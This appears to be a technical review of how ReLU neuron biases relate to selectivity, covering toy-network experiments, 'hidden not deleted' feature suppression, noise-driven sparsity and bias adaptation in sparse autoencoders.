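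Gurnee and colleagues found that most neurons with very high firing rates are in the first quarter of the network. Few of these neurons are universal, and nearly all have input and output weights that point in almost opposite directions. An average over that quarter therefore mixes neurons that fire almost constantly with neurons that hardly ever fire.

A direct test would measure each neuron's bias and selectivity in one model and compare them within and between layers. Gurnee and colleagues' layer-by-layer breakdown of GPT-2 Medium includes weight norms, firing rates, skew and kurtosis, but not biases.

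### What a low firing rate leaves open

A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens may respond to one feature that occurs in 1% of them, or to a hundred features that each occur in 0.01%. To find out which, researchers have to look at the inputs that make the neuron fire.

This is easy if the hundred features are equally common, since 20 random firings would include about 18 different features. It is much harder if one feature dominates. If that feature accounts for 99% of the firings and several rare ones share the rest, 20 random firings will include only the main feature 82% of the time, and it takes about 300 firings to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the others.

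Statistics from a labelled dataset can also hide a neuron's other features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of papers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of titles it fires on with the share of its firings that are correct, was above 0.95. But in the raw counts, paper titles made up less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were section titles.

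Sampling can produce this result. Suppose that in every 10,000 tokens, one belongs to a paper title and two belong to section titles, and the neuron fires on all three. A balanced test set of 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens would have only about a one in five chance of including a section-title token. The neuron would look like an almost perfect detector of paper titles, even though two thirds of its firings in ordinary text are on section titles.

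The number of features also depends on what counts as one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons, which could count as three features or as one, cutlery. The researchers also found neurons that fired for the names of particular kinds of athletes, but average activations for every token in the vocabulary showed that most of these neurons responded to the sport in general. The apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. No statistic of a single neuron, including its bias, can show where one feature ends and the next begins.

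### How the bias enters the selectivity score

The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues avoid these problems because the experimenters know every feature. However, the responses used to calculate the score r already include the bias, which weakens the evidence in a different way.

Take a neuron whose weighted inputs from four features are 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The table changes only its bias:

| Bias | Response to the main feature | Response to each of the others | r |
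|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| +0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, so we can't infer from the score alone how strongly they favour the main feature. In the last row the neuron never responds to a single feature and scores 0, which is lower than the 0.25 it would get for responding equally to all four.

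A positive bias distorts the score even more with 512 features, the number used in the experiments. Suppose a neuron's weights are perfectly selective, giving 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other 511. With a bias of +0.1, it outputs 1.1 for its own feature and 0.1 for each of the others, so r is 1.1/52.2, or about 0.02, which makes the neuron look highly polysemantic. Subtracting its response to an empty input would bring the score back to 1.

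A negative bias can make random weights look selective. If the weighted inputs from 512 features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest is typically about 3.0 and the second largest about 2.7. With a bias of −2.8, only one feature then activates the neuron, and r is 1. A layer of untrained neurons would therefore show some link between negative biases and high scores.

Training had clearly given the monosemantic neurons weights that favour one feature. Each switched on when its feature reached a strength of about 0.4, so its bias was about 40% of the size of its weighted input from that feature at full strength. No other feature activated the neuron when presented alone, so each of the others must have contributed less than that 40%. With random weights, the second-strongest feature would contribute about 90% as much as the strongest.

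Those weights still need the bias, because the 512 features overlap in the 64 input numbers. Suppose a neuron's weights point exactly at its own feature and give a response of 1. By a rough calculation, its responses to the other features are typically around 0.125 in size, and about half of them are positive. The positive ones add up to about 25, so without a bias r would be only about 0.04. The largest is about 0.38, so a bias that sets a threshold of 0.4 would remove them all and raise r to 1.

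A good reason to include the bias in the score is that later layers receive only the ReLU's output, so a weak response below the threshold doesn't affect them. A monosemantic neuron is by definition one that *fires* for a single feature, and r measures this with the neuron's actual bias.

The score is a fair measure of what a neuron passes on, but it is poor evidence that the bias predicts selectivity, because the score is calculated using the bias. A better test would measure selectivity from the weights alone, for example by dividing the second-largest weighted input by the largest, and then check whether neurons with higher thresholds have lower ratios. Jermyn and colleagues didn't report such a comparison.

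### Unused neurons and neurons with positive biases

Some neurons in these networks don't fit a simple relationship between bias and the number of features they respond to. The clearest examples come from the networks that Jermyn and colleagues initialized with biases near −1.

In the network with the highest learning rate, some neurons had larger negative biases than the monosemantic ones. These neurons rarely fired, even when several features were active, and Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the network didn't seem to use them. The researchers found none in the networks with lower learning rates, so such neurons may not be typical. But in the network with the highest learning rate, a search for selective neurons that picked the most negative biases would have found the unused ones first.

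Jermyn and colleagues do not know what the neurons with small biases and small weights are for. The score r is a ratio, so a neuron with tiny weights can get the same score as one that matters to the output.

The neurons with positive biases respond to most features, and the researchers worked out what they do. Each network with 64 input numbers had exactly 65 of these neurons, whatever its learning rate. The number increased with the size of the input. With 32 input numbers there were 33, and with 128 there were 130, counting neurons with a bias above 0.05.

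Together these neurons calculate a nearly linear function. Jermyn and colleagues multiplied the fixed projection by the weights into and out of the positive-bias neurons, which gives a map from the 512 true features to the 512 outputs. Its singular values, which measure how much the map stretches its input in different directions, were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. The map therefore leaves some directions nearly unchanged and removes the rest. It can preserve at most 64 directions because all the information passes through 64 numbers.

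Such a map returns a small share of each feature to its own output. If the map is a projection onto 64 of the 512 dimensions, that share averages 64/512, or 0.125. For most features, the neurons' measured combined contribution rose by 0.09 to 0.16 per unit of feature strength, which fits this average.

The linear neurons' small contribution corrects an error that the monosemantic neurons can't avoid. Monosemantic neurons output zero when the signal is weak, but the best estimate is slightly above zero because there is always some chance that the feature is present.

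Their positive biases keep the ReLU from cutting off the weighted inputs. These biases would also add a constant to every output, but the output weights cancel nearly all of it, leaving less than 0.005.

Jermyn and colleagues couldn't explain why there are slightly more neurons than input dimensions. The cancellation may be the reason. To preserve 64 directions, 64 neurons would need linearly independent output weight vectors, and those vectors, multiplied by positive biases, could not sum to zero. One more neuron makes the cancellation possible. This accounts for the counts of 65 and 33, but not for the second extra neuron among the 130.

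In these networks, a positive bias indicates that a neuron responds to many features, but the individual responses mean little because, as long as the ReLU never sets any of these neurons to zero, mixing them with one another and adjusting the output weights to compensate would leave the network's output unchanged.

### A feature hidden behind a bias

A neuron can also be inactive while its weights still respond to a feature. *Hidden not Deleted* examines whether networks trained to stop outputting one feature have lost it or only hidden it.

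The networks compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them through a ReLU with one readout bias per feature. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in the compressed space. The networks first learned to reconstruct all the features. Training then continued with a heavy penalty on the output for B, while the encoder, which compresses the input, stayed fixed.

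The researchers measured how well the output for B distinguished inputs that contain B from inputs that don't. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the averages for 30 networks:

| Readout for B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 0.853 |
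| After training with the penalty | 0.504 |
| Earlier bias put back | 0.820 |
| Earlier weights put back | 0.557 |
| Earlier weights and bias put back | 0.853 |

The penalty made the output for B almost useless, but restoring the bias brought back most of its ability to distinguish inputs with B from those without. In a larger set of 100 networks, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. With a cut-off chosen to give about 1% false alarms, the readout detected 35.5% of the inputs with B, and the actual false-alarm rate was 1.09%. It still estimated B's strength poorly, as the mean squared error on inputs with B fell only from 0.397 to 0.223.

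Changing the bias alone is also enough to silence the output. When the researchers let the penalty change only the biases, the networks detected 0.8% of inputs with B, about the same as when it could change the whole readout. When it could change only the weights, the networks still detected 20.7%.

Restoring the bias works because B still raises the pre-activation of its own readout. One unit of B increased that pre-activation in all 100 networks, but the pre-activation had fallen so low that the ReLU still output zero.

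They also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative pre-activations into positive outputs, but this failed badly. Suppose B adds 0.5 to the pre-activation, A subtracts 0.5, and the bias is −0.8. An input with only B then gives −0.3, and an input with only A gives −1.3. The absolute values are 0.3 and 1.3, so the output is larger for A, the wrong feature. In all 100 networks, every input with only A gave a higher output than every input with only B. A larger output therefore doesn't prove that a neuron has regained its feature, so the test has to include inputs that lack that feature.

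No bias could have made the recovery perfect, because a bias moves the cut-off without changing the order of the weighted inputs. Suppose a strong instance of B gives a weighted input of 0.9, interference from other features gives 0.5, and a weak instance of B gives 0.4. With a bias of −1, the unit doesn't fire for any of the three. With a bias of −0.45, it fires for the strong instance and the interference. Any bias that makes the unit fire for the weak instance also makes it fire more strongly for the interference.

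Interference limited the recovery. With the bias restored, the readout separated inputs containing only B from inputs containing only A with an AUROC of 0.946, but this fell to 0.840 when other features were also active. Some inputs are impossible to tell apart because A and B have opposite directions. For example, A alone at 0.3 produces the same compressed state as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3. However, the recovery did not require opposite directions. Restoring the bias gave an average AUROC of about 0.81 at each of the 15 angles tested between A and B.

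The recovery depends more on which parts of the network can change. In networks with an extra trainable layer before the readout, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before the penalty. Restoring both the weights and the bias raised it only to 0.688, because the extra layer had also changed. With GELU in place of the ReLU, the penalty shrank the typical output to about a twentieth of its size, but AUROC stayed at 0.851. GELU doesn't cut negative values off at zero, so the order of the outputs survived and restoring the bias wasn't needed to recover it.

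When the encoder could change at the same rate as the readout, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, about chance. The direction also shrank without the penalty on B. The researchers took networks with a silenced readout, unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs, and the length fell to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B removed from the inputs, the length stayed at 0.2. B interferes with the other outputs without helping them, so training shrinks its direction.

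Even after the encoder had changed, a flexible classifier could still detect B in the compressed state, though its AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.722. A simple linear classifier was close to chance, and adding a little noise brought the flexible one down to chance too.

These results concern readout units with known targets, and the researchers had saved the earlier biases. *Hidden not Deleted* does not claim that language models behave the same way. But the ordering argument applies to any ReLU neuron, and it suggests an easier method when no earlier bias is available, which is to record the neuron's weighted input directly. That input already contains anything a different bias could reveal.

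### Checks that separate these cases

A neuron with a large negative bias may be selective, polysemantic, unused or silenced. The table lists what one would expect to measure in a toy network for each kind, along with the linear neurons, which have positive biases:

| Neuron | Firing rate | Shape of the pre-activation | Weighted inputs from single features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires for one rare feature | Low | High skew and kurtosis | One stands out |
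| Fires for several rare features | Low | High skew and kurtosis | Several stand out |
| Unused | Near zero | Close to a bell curve | None stands out |
| Silenced but still responding to a rare feature | Near zero | High skew and kurtosis | One stands out |
| Linear | Near 100% | Close to a bell curve | Many are similar |

The most informative check is to present each feature alone and record the neuron's response before and after adding the bias. The responses before the bias show which features the weights favour, and those after it show which features the neuron passes on. Adding the bias can reduce the number of features the neuron responds to from several to one, or from one to none. The difference between the two largest weighted inputs is especially useful because the bias can't change it.

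Firing rates, or the standardized threshold, identify neurons that are nearly always on or off. Skew and kurtosis help distinguish among the silent ones, because a neuron that reacts strongly to a rare feature has a lopsided pre-activation distribution even if it never fires.

Presenting features one at a time misses weak features that cross the threshold together. Running ordinary inputs through the network shows how often this happens.

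Researchers can't present every feature to a language model on its own, so they have to examine the neuron's whole activation range on real text. The strongest examples alone can mislead, as they did for the neuron that seemed to respond only to German words beginning with "Schönhe". Randomly sampled activations from the middle and lower parts of the range reveal more. For rare features, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* recommends looking at the strongest activations in text where the suspected feature shouldn't occur, such as documents with little French for a French neuron.

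Ablation tests whether the network uses a neuron's response by setting the activation to zero and checking which predictions get worse. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, ablating the French neuron hardly changed the loss on other kinds of text. This is evidence that the neuron is selective, but it could also respond to a feature that appears once in a million tokens, which would barely affect the average loss.

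A neuron may respond to a feature even if ablating the neuron has no effect. The same study found neurons that tracked people's gender and occupation and whether they were alive, but ablating these neurons one at a time barely affected the model's answers. Other neurons may carry the same information, or an earlier layer may already have computed it.

A more targeted ablation removes a neuron's contribution to only one later component. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium and one attention head in the next layer. Without the neuron's positive activations, the head attended less to the marker at the start of the text and produced a larger output, so the neuron normally reduces the head's output.

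## Does a negative bias cause selectivity or follow from training?

In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, selective neurons ended up with negative biases. A high threshold early in training may have pushed these neurons to specialise. Or they may have specialised for some other reason, and training may then have lowered their biases because filtering reduced the loss. To find out, researchers have to set the biases themselves and see whether selectivity changes.

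### Starting the biases at −1

Jermyn and colleagues made the initial biases negative by subtracting 1 from their usual small random values. With these biases, no neuron fires at first, so there is no gradient and training stalls. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly pulled them towards zero until some neurons fired and the networks could train normally. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so that the final networks would be minima of the original loss.

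With ordinary starting biases, the number of monosemantic neurons depended heavily on the learning rate. When the biases started negative, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was about the same or slightly lower. The monosemantic neurons still had negative biases at the end of training, long after the intervention had stopped.

The researchers then varied the starting bias at five feature densities between 1/16 and 1/256. When the bias started below about −√ε, where ε is the feature density, 30–50% of neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neuron per feature. Above that level, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped sharply. The critical value is −0.25 at a density of 1/16 and about −0.06 at 1/256. Since √ε is also their estimate of a neuron's typical weighted input at the start of training, the method stops working roughly where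 the threshold no longer exceeds that input. Lowering the starting bias further below the critical value made little difference, presumably because the decay raises it again before learning begins.

This is good evidence that the bias influences selectivity, because the researchers changed only the biases and the weights came out different. But the intervention also changes the order in which neurons start to learn. As the biases decay, the neurons with the strongest responses cross their thresholds first, and this may explain part of the effect.

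GELU networks also became monosemantic, but only for a narrow range of starting biases. The best value was about −1, slightly below GELU's minimum point, and it shifted a little with the learning rate. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why this value works best. They recommend scaling the initial weights so that activations are small compared with 1, since otherwise the starting bias has little effect.

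### When a negative start is not enough

When trained to compute absolute differences, several networks that started with biases near −1 remained largely polysemantic. Slower bias decay or a higher learning rate fixed this. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that this task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful range before the neurons have specialized in particular features.

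The same problem appeared with very sparse data. When each feature appears rarely, the network learns slowly, and most of the negative bias had decayed before the loss began to fall. These networks had fewer monosemantic neurons, and slower decay again increased their number. In both cases, the negative bias seems to matter *while* the weights are forming.

Dense data causes a different problem, which slower decay can't solve. The number of monosemantic neurons was highest at a density of about 1/32, when a typical input contained 16 features, a quarter of the number of input dimensions. It declined smoothly as density increased further, and almost none were left once there were more than twice as many active features as dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues explain this with a result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Exact recovery requires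 a number of measurements at least proportional to Nε log(1/ε), where N is the number of features and ε is the average fraction active. With too many active features, only approximate recovery is possible, and neurons that each detect one feature become less useful.

Jermyn and colleagues also tested other widths, including layers with fewer neurons than features, as language models probably have. With a negative start, a large fraction of neurons became monosemantic even in these layers, which did not happen with ordinary starting biases. The paper describes this as costing nothing in loss, but its own comparison is less favourable:

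| Hidden neurons (512 features) | Loss with a negative start, compared with an ordinary start |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

The researchers tentatively think polysemanticity compensates for a network having too few neurons. If so, starting training with negative biases can make such a network more selective than is best for its task.

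### Selectivity without a negative start

Jermyn and colleagues compared negative initial biases with an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the loss function proportional to the neurons' activations. The best network trained with the penalty was about as monosemantic as the one with negative initial biases, and its loss was similar or slightly higher. Because the penalty changes what training minimises, a strong one hurts performance and a weak one leaves more polysemantic neurons. Negative initial biases don't change the loss function and only affect which minimum training reaches.

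Setting the bias is therefore not the only way to get selective neurons. But an L1 penalty also pushes biases down, because lowering an active neuron's bias reduces its activation. So the comparison doesn't show that neurons can become selective without a threshold.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* comes closer to showing this, with a theorem about a two-layer ReLU network that has no biases. Its inputs belong to clusters, its hidden weights start small and random, and its output weights start at zero. Early in training, each hidden neuron's weight vector turns towards the directions used by a single cluster. The theorem covers only the direction of the weights in this early phase, in the limit of very small initial weights. A neuron whose weights favour one cluster can still fire for others. Even so, the theorem shows that weights can specialise without a negative bias.

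Pressure to fire rarely can also make neurons less selective. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which sparse regularization or noise in the neurons caused polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues likewise report that neurons can become polysemantic because of the network's starting weights or regularization, even if the network has enough dimensions to keep all its features separate.

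### Why larger learning rates lower the bias

In networks with ordinary starting biases, Jermyn and colleagues found that higher learning rates led to more negative biases and more monosemantic neurons. They think the networks had reached different minima of the loss, but they don't explain why larger steps would favour minima with negative biases. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues found a possible mechanism in a simpler network in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2023).

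The data is a form of sparse coding. Each input has d coordinates, one of which contains a positive or negative signal. Every coordinate also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The network has to report the sign of the signal. The main example has 200 coordinates and a signal strength of 3.

The network has two neurons for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values:

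f(x) = a⁺ Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σᵢ ReLU(−xᵢ + b)

Training adjusts only three numbers: the output weights a⁺ and a⁻, and a bias b shared by all the neurons. With a bias of zero, noise alone makes each neuron fire half the time. A good solution has output weights of opposite sign and a negative b, which filters out the noise.

Ahn and colleagues trained this network with different step sizes and compared the results after the same total training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). The bias barely changed at step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025. At 0.0025, the bias clearly fell and test accuracy was higher, but the loss no longer decreased steadily and the sum of the output weights oscillated.

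Noise causes these swings. Let A = d(a⁺ + a⁻), and let g(b) be the average output of a neuron that receives only noise. Together, the neurons add about A·g(b) to the network's output on every input, regardless of the correct answer. Training can remove this error by bringing A to zero or by lowering b until g(b) is small.

With small steps, A reaches zero first, because the gradient changes it much faster than it changes b. Once A is zero the error is gone, and the bias stays where it is. With larger steps, A overshoots zero. Near zero, each step multiplies it by roughly

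1 − ηd² g(b)²/2

where η is the step size. If this factor is below −1, A changes sign and grows with every step. Each swing also lowers the bias a little, whatever the sign of A, and the swings continue until g(b) is small enough for A to settle. Since g(0)² = 1/(2π), they begin when η exceeds 8π/d², which is about 0.0006 for 200 coordinates.

| Step size η | Factor on A when b = 0 | Final bias |
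|---|---|---|
| 4π/d² | 0 | Near 0 |
| 6π/d² | −0.5 | Near 0 |
| 10π/d² | −1.5 | Below −0.087 |
| 40π/d² | −9 | Below about −0.57 |

The data and noise are the same in every row, so these differences in the bias come entirely from the step size. "Edge of stability" refers to a wider pattern in which training with a constant step size η increases the curvature of the loss surface to around 2/η, where gradient descent becomes unstable.

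Ahn and colleagues proved the critical step size for a simplified system, which they call the mean model, that tracks only A and b. The mean model approximates the ReLU network early in training, but the evidence for the ReLU network comes from simulations. They also trained a network that has to learn which directions carry the signal, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image model, on a two-class image task. In both, biases again fell steadily while the loss went up and down, though Ahn and colleagues have no proof for either case.

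Each neuron in the basic network read a single coordinate from the beginning, so larger steps made the bias negative without making the weights more selective. This suggests that in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, larger steps might first have lowered the biases, and the higher thresholds might then have made the weights more selective. Their experiment with negative initial biases fits this explanation, because the learning rate mattered little when the biases started low enough. But it still mattered for absolute differences, and their networks used squared error, a different optimiser and a learning rate that shrank during training. Nobody seems to have checked whether these networks went through the same oscillations.

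### Training with noisy inputs

Adding noise to the training data can also make biases negative, as in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023). (Trenton Bricken also led *Towards Monosemanticity*, a separate 2023 study.) Their main network has one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons. They trained it to reproduce small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, or 256-number summaries of them, from versions with added Gaussian noise.

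If the noise in each input number has standard deviation σ, its effect on the pre-activation has standard deviation ‖w‖σ. When a neuron should be silent but its clean pre-activation is zero, noise produces an average output of 0.4 times that standard deviation. The average falls to 0.083 times if the clean pre-activation is one standard deviation below zero, and to 0.0004 times if it is three below. A more negative bias can increase this distance, measured in standard deviations, but longer weights can't because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

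Noise also favors neurons that differ from one another. Two active neurons with similar weights pick up the same noise, so their errors add up in the output. Training can reduce this combined error by giving the neurons weights for distinct parts of the data and by keeping both inactive most of the time.

The trained networks behaved as this analysis predicts. Biases became more negative in proportion to the noise variance, up to a cut-off, and fewer neurons fired for each input. All 10,000 neurons converged on almost the same bias and almost the same weight vector length. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the separate biases with a single shared one, performance and sparsity hardly changed.

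Here too, the effect of a bias depends on the size of the weights. Strong noise makes the inputs larger, so the network has to shrink its weights before a moderate bias can silence a neuron. This delayed the drop in firing rates at the highest noise levels. The drop came sooner when the researchers started with smaller weights.

Firing rates mostly stayed low after the researchers had gradually removed the noise. They found the same in small GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia text, with noise added before each multi-layer perceptron and removed later. The table gives the percentage of active neurons in each of the three layers:

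| Layer | Trained without noise | Trained with noise of σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 13% |

The noise did not significantly affect these models' final performance, except at the highest level tested, σ = 8. In AlexNet, an older image model, earlier exposure to noise reduced validation accuracy from 82% to about 62%.

Noise does not always lead to a sparse solution. With plain stochastic gradient descent, one network trained on the 256-number summaries kept about half its neurons active, and its biases did not change. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate combined with a large batch size. In networks with three hidden layers, when noise was added only at a later layer, the earlier layers increased their weights and biases until their outputs drowned out the noise. These large biases were therefore not thresholds for filtering it.

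These experiments are better evidence about firing rates than about selectivity. Many neurons trained on noisy images developed recognisable patterns, such as detectors for edges at a particular angle. But nobody has a list of the true features of these photographs, and the researchers judged the patterns by eye. They suggest that noise might reduce polysemanticity, but did not test this.

### Noise or overlapping features?

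If noise can make a bias negative, the size of the bias might measure noise rather than interference between features. A reader raised this possibility in an online discussion of Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, saying that the negative bias in earlier sparse coding work corresponds to the input's noise level. The researchers replied that their inputs contain no noise and maintained that the bias removes interference.

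Both explanations can be right, because a neuron's threshold acts only on the weighted sum, where noise and interference look much alike. By the earlier rough calculation, interference in the standard network has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the selective neurons switch on at about twice that, 0.4. Adding input noise that also contributes 0.2 would raise the total standard deviation to 0.28, because independent variances add, and a threshold of two standard deviations would rise to 0.57. Doubling the number of active features from eight to sixteen, without noise, would have about the same effect, so the biases alone could not distinguish the two networks.

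However, training can often reduce interference by rearranging the directions of features, while no rearrangement avoids noise that is equally strong in every direction. A useful experiment would vary noise and feature density separately in a network with known features. The same reader predicted that a little noise would change the activations of the polysemantic neurons but not the monosemantic ones. The researchers had not tested this.

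Bias size is an even less direct measure of either disturbance in a trained network. The networks of Bricken and colleagues stayed sparse after the noise was removed, so a bias can reflect noise that is no longer present.

### Setting biases in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct test because their designers want selective neurons and can choose how the biases change. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces group bias adaptation, which gives each neuron a target firing rate and adjusts its bias to reach that rate, instead of learning the bias through ordinary training.

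Gradient descent trains the weights as usual. Every 50 steps, the algorithm checks how often each neuron has fired. If the rate is above the target, the algorithm lowers the neuron's bias by a small fraction of its strongest recent pre-activation. If the neuron has fired on fewer than one in a million inputs, the algorithm raises the bias so that the neuron doesn't stay silent. Biases start at zero and must stay between −1 and 0. Every input vector has length 1, so that range has a consistent meaning.

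A single target would suit either common or rare features, but not both, so Chen and colleagues divide the neurons into groups, by default ten, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. Jermyn and colleagues had also tried adjusting biases according to firing rates, but in their toy networks this worked no better than simple decay.

Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 66,000 neurons on activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared their method, group bias adaptation, with an L1 penalty and with TopK, which keeps only the K strongest activations for each input. At the same number of active neurons, group bias adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than the L1 penalty. It also did better than a version with one target for all neurons.

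The true features of Qwen are unknown, so the researchers measured consistency instead. They trained each type of autoencoder three times from different random starting points and checked whether the same features reappeared. Group bias adaptation was more consistent than TopK, but less consistent than the L1 penalty in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the comparison among the 0.05% of neurons with the strongest activations. Features that reappear across runs could still be polysemantic, so consistency is indirect evidence of selectivity.

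### How a threshold can make weights selective

Chen and colleagues also prove that a fixed negative bias can lead to selective weights. Their theorem covers a simplified autoencoder in which all neurons have the same constant bias and only the directions of their weight vectors change. The inputs are sparse mixtures of features with random directions. At each step, a neuron's weights move towards a weighted sum of the inputs, in which inputs that activate the neuron more strongly count more.

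A small calculation shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of inputs, and all other features together act like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A neuron that happens to be slightly aligned with the feature receives an extra 1 when it is present. A well-aligned neuron receives an extra 3. The table gives the share of the neuron's firings in which the feature is present:

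| Threshold | Slightly aligned neuron | Well-aligned neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 27% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 79% |

With no threshold, the neuron learns from a mixture of almost everything. With a threshold of 3, its feature is already heavily over-represented among the inputs that train it, so the weights turn towards that feature, which then becomes even more common among the inputs that make the neuron fire. With a threshold of 5, the neuron would at first fire on fewer than one in a million inputs, so it would hardly learn.

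According to the theorem, for a large number of features n, the threshold must lie between about √(log n) and √(2 log n) standard deviations of the weighted input, or roughly 3.0 to 4.3 for 10,000 features. The lower limit can be higher, depending on how the features' strengths vary and how crowded the space is. In d dimensions, the threshold must also exceed about √(2 log(n/d)). For 1,000 dimensions, this is 4.3 with ten million features and 5.3 with a billion. More crowding therefore requires a more negative bias, but in this example a hundredfold increase in features adds only about one standard deviation.

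The theorem also requires enough neurons for at least one to start out slightly aligned with each feature. Even at the lowest permitted threshold, this takes at least about n^1.5 neurons for n features, or a million for 10,000 features. The number is this high partly because the proof assumes neurons don't affect each other. In simulations where they did, far fewer were enough. Once one neuron has learned a feature, that feature is no longer part of the reconstruction error, so training does little to push other neurons toward it.

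*On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (2021) already proved that a related network's weights approach the true ones when the bias is held constant. According to that paper, earlier analyses of ordinary sparse autoencoders required the bias to shrink at every step.

The right bias is not enough to recover features that often occur together. Chen and colleagues measure co-occurrence as the largest fraction of one feature's occurrences that also contain another given feature. Their theorem requires this fraction to be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as the fraction approached 1/16 (1/√256). Two features that usually appear together cross a neuron's threshold together, so the neuron has few chances to learn one without the other.

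The theorem also assumes that all features are roughly equally common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several kinds of autoencoder on synthetic data with varying feature frequencies, and all of them recovered only the most frequent features. Group bias adaptation addresses this problem with its separate target rates, and Chen and colleagues report that neurons mainly learn features about as frequent as their targets. Nobody seems to have tried the method on that synthetic test.
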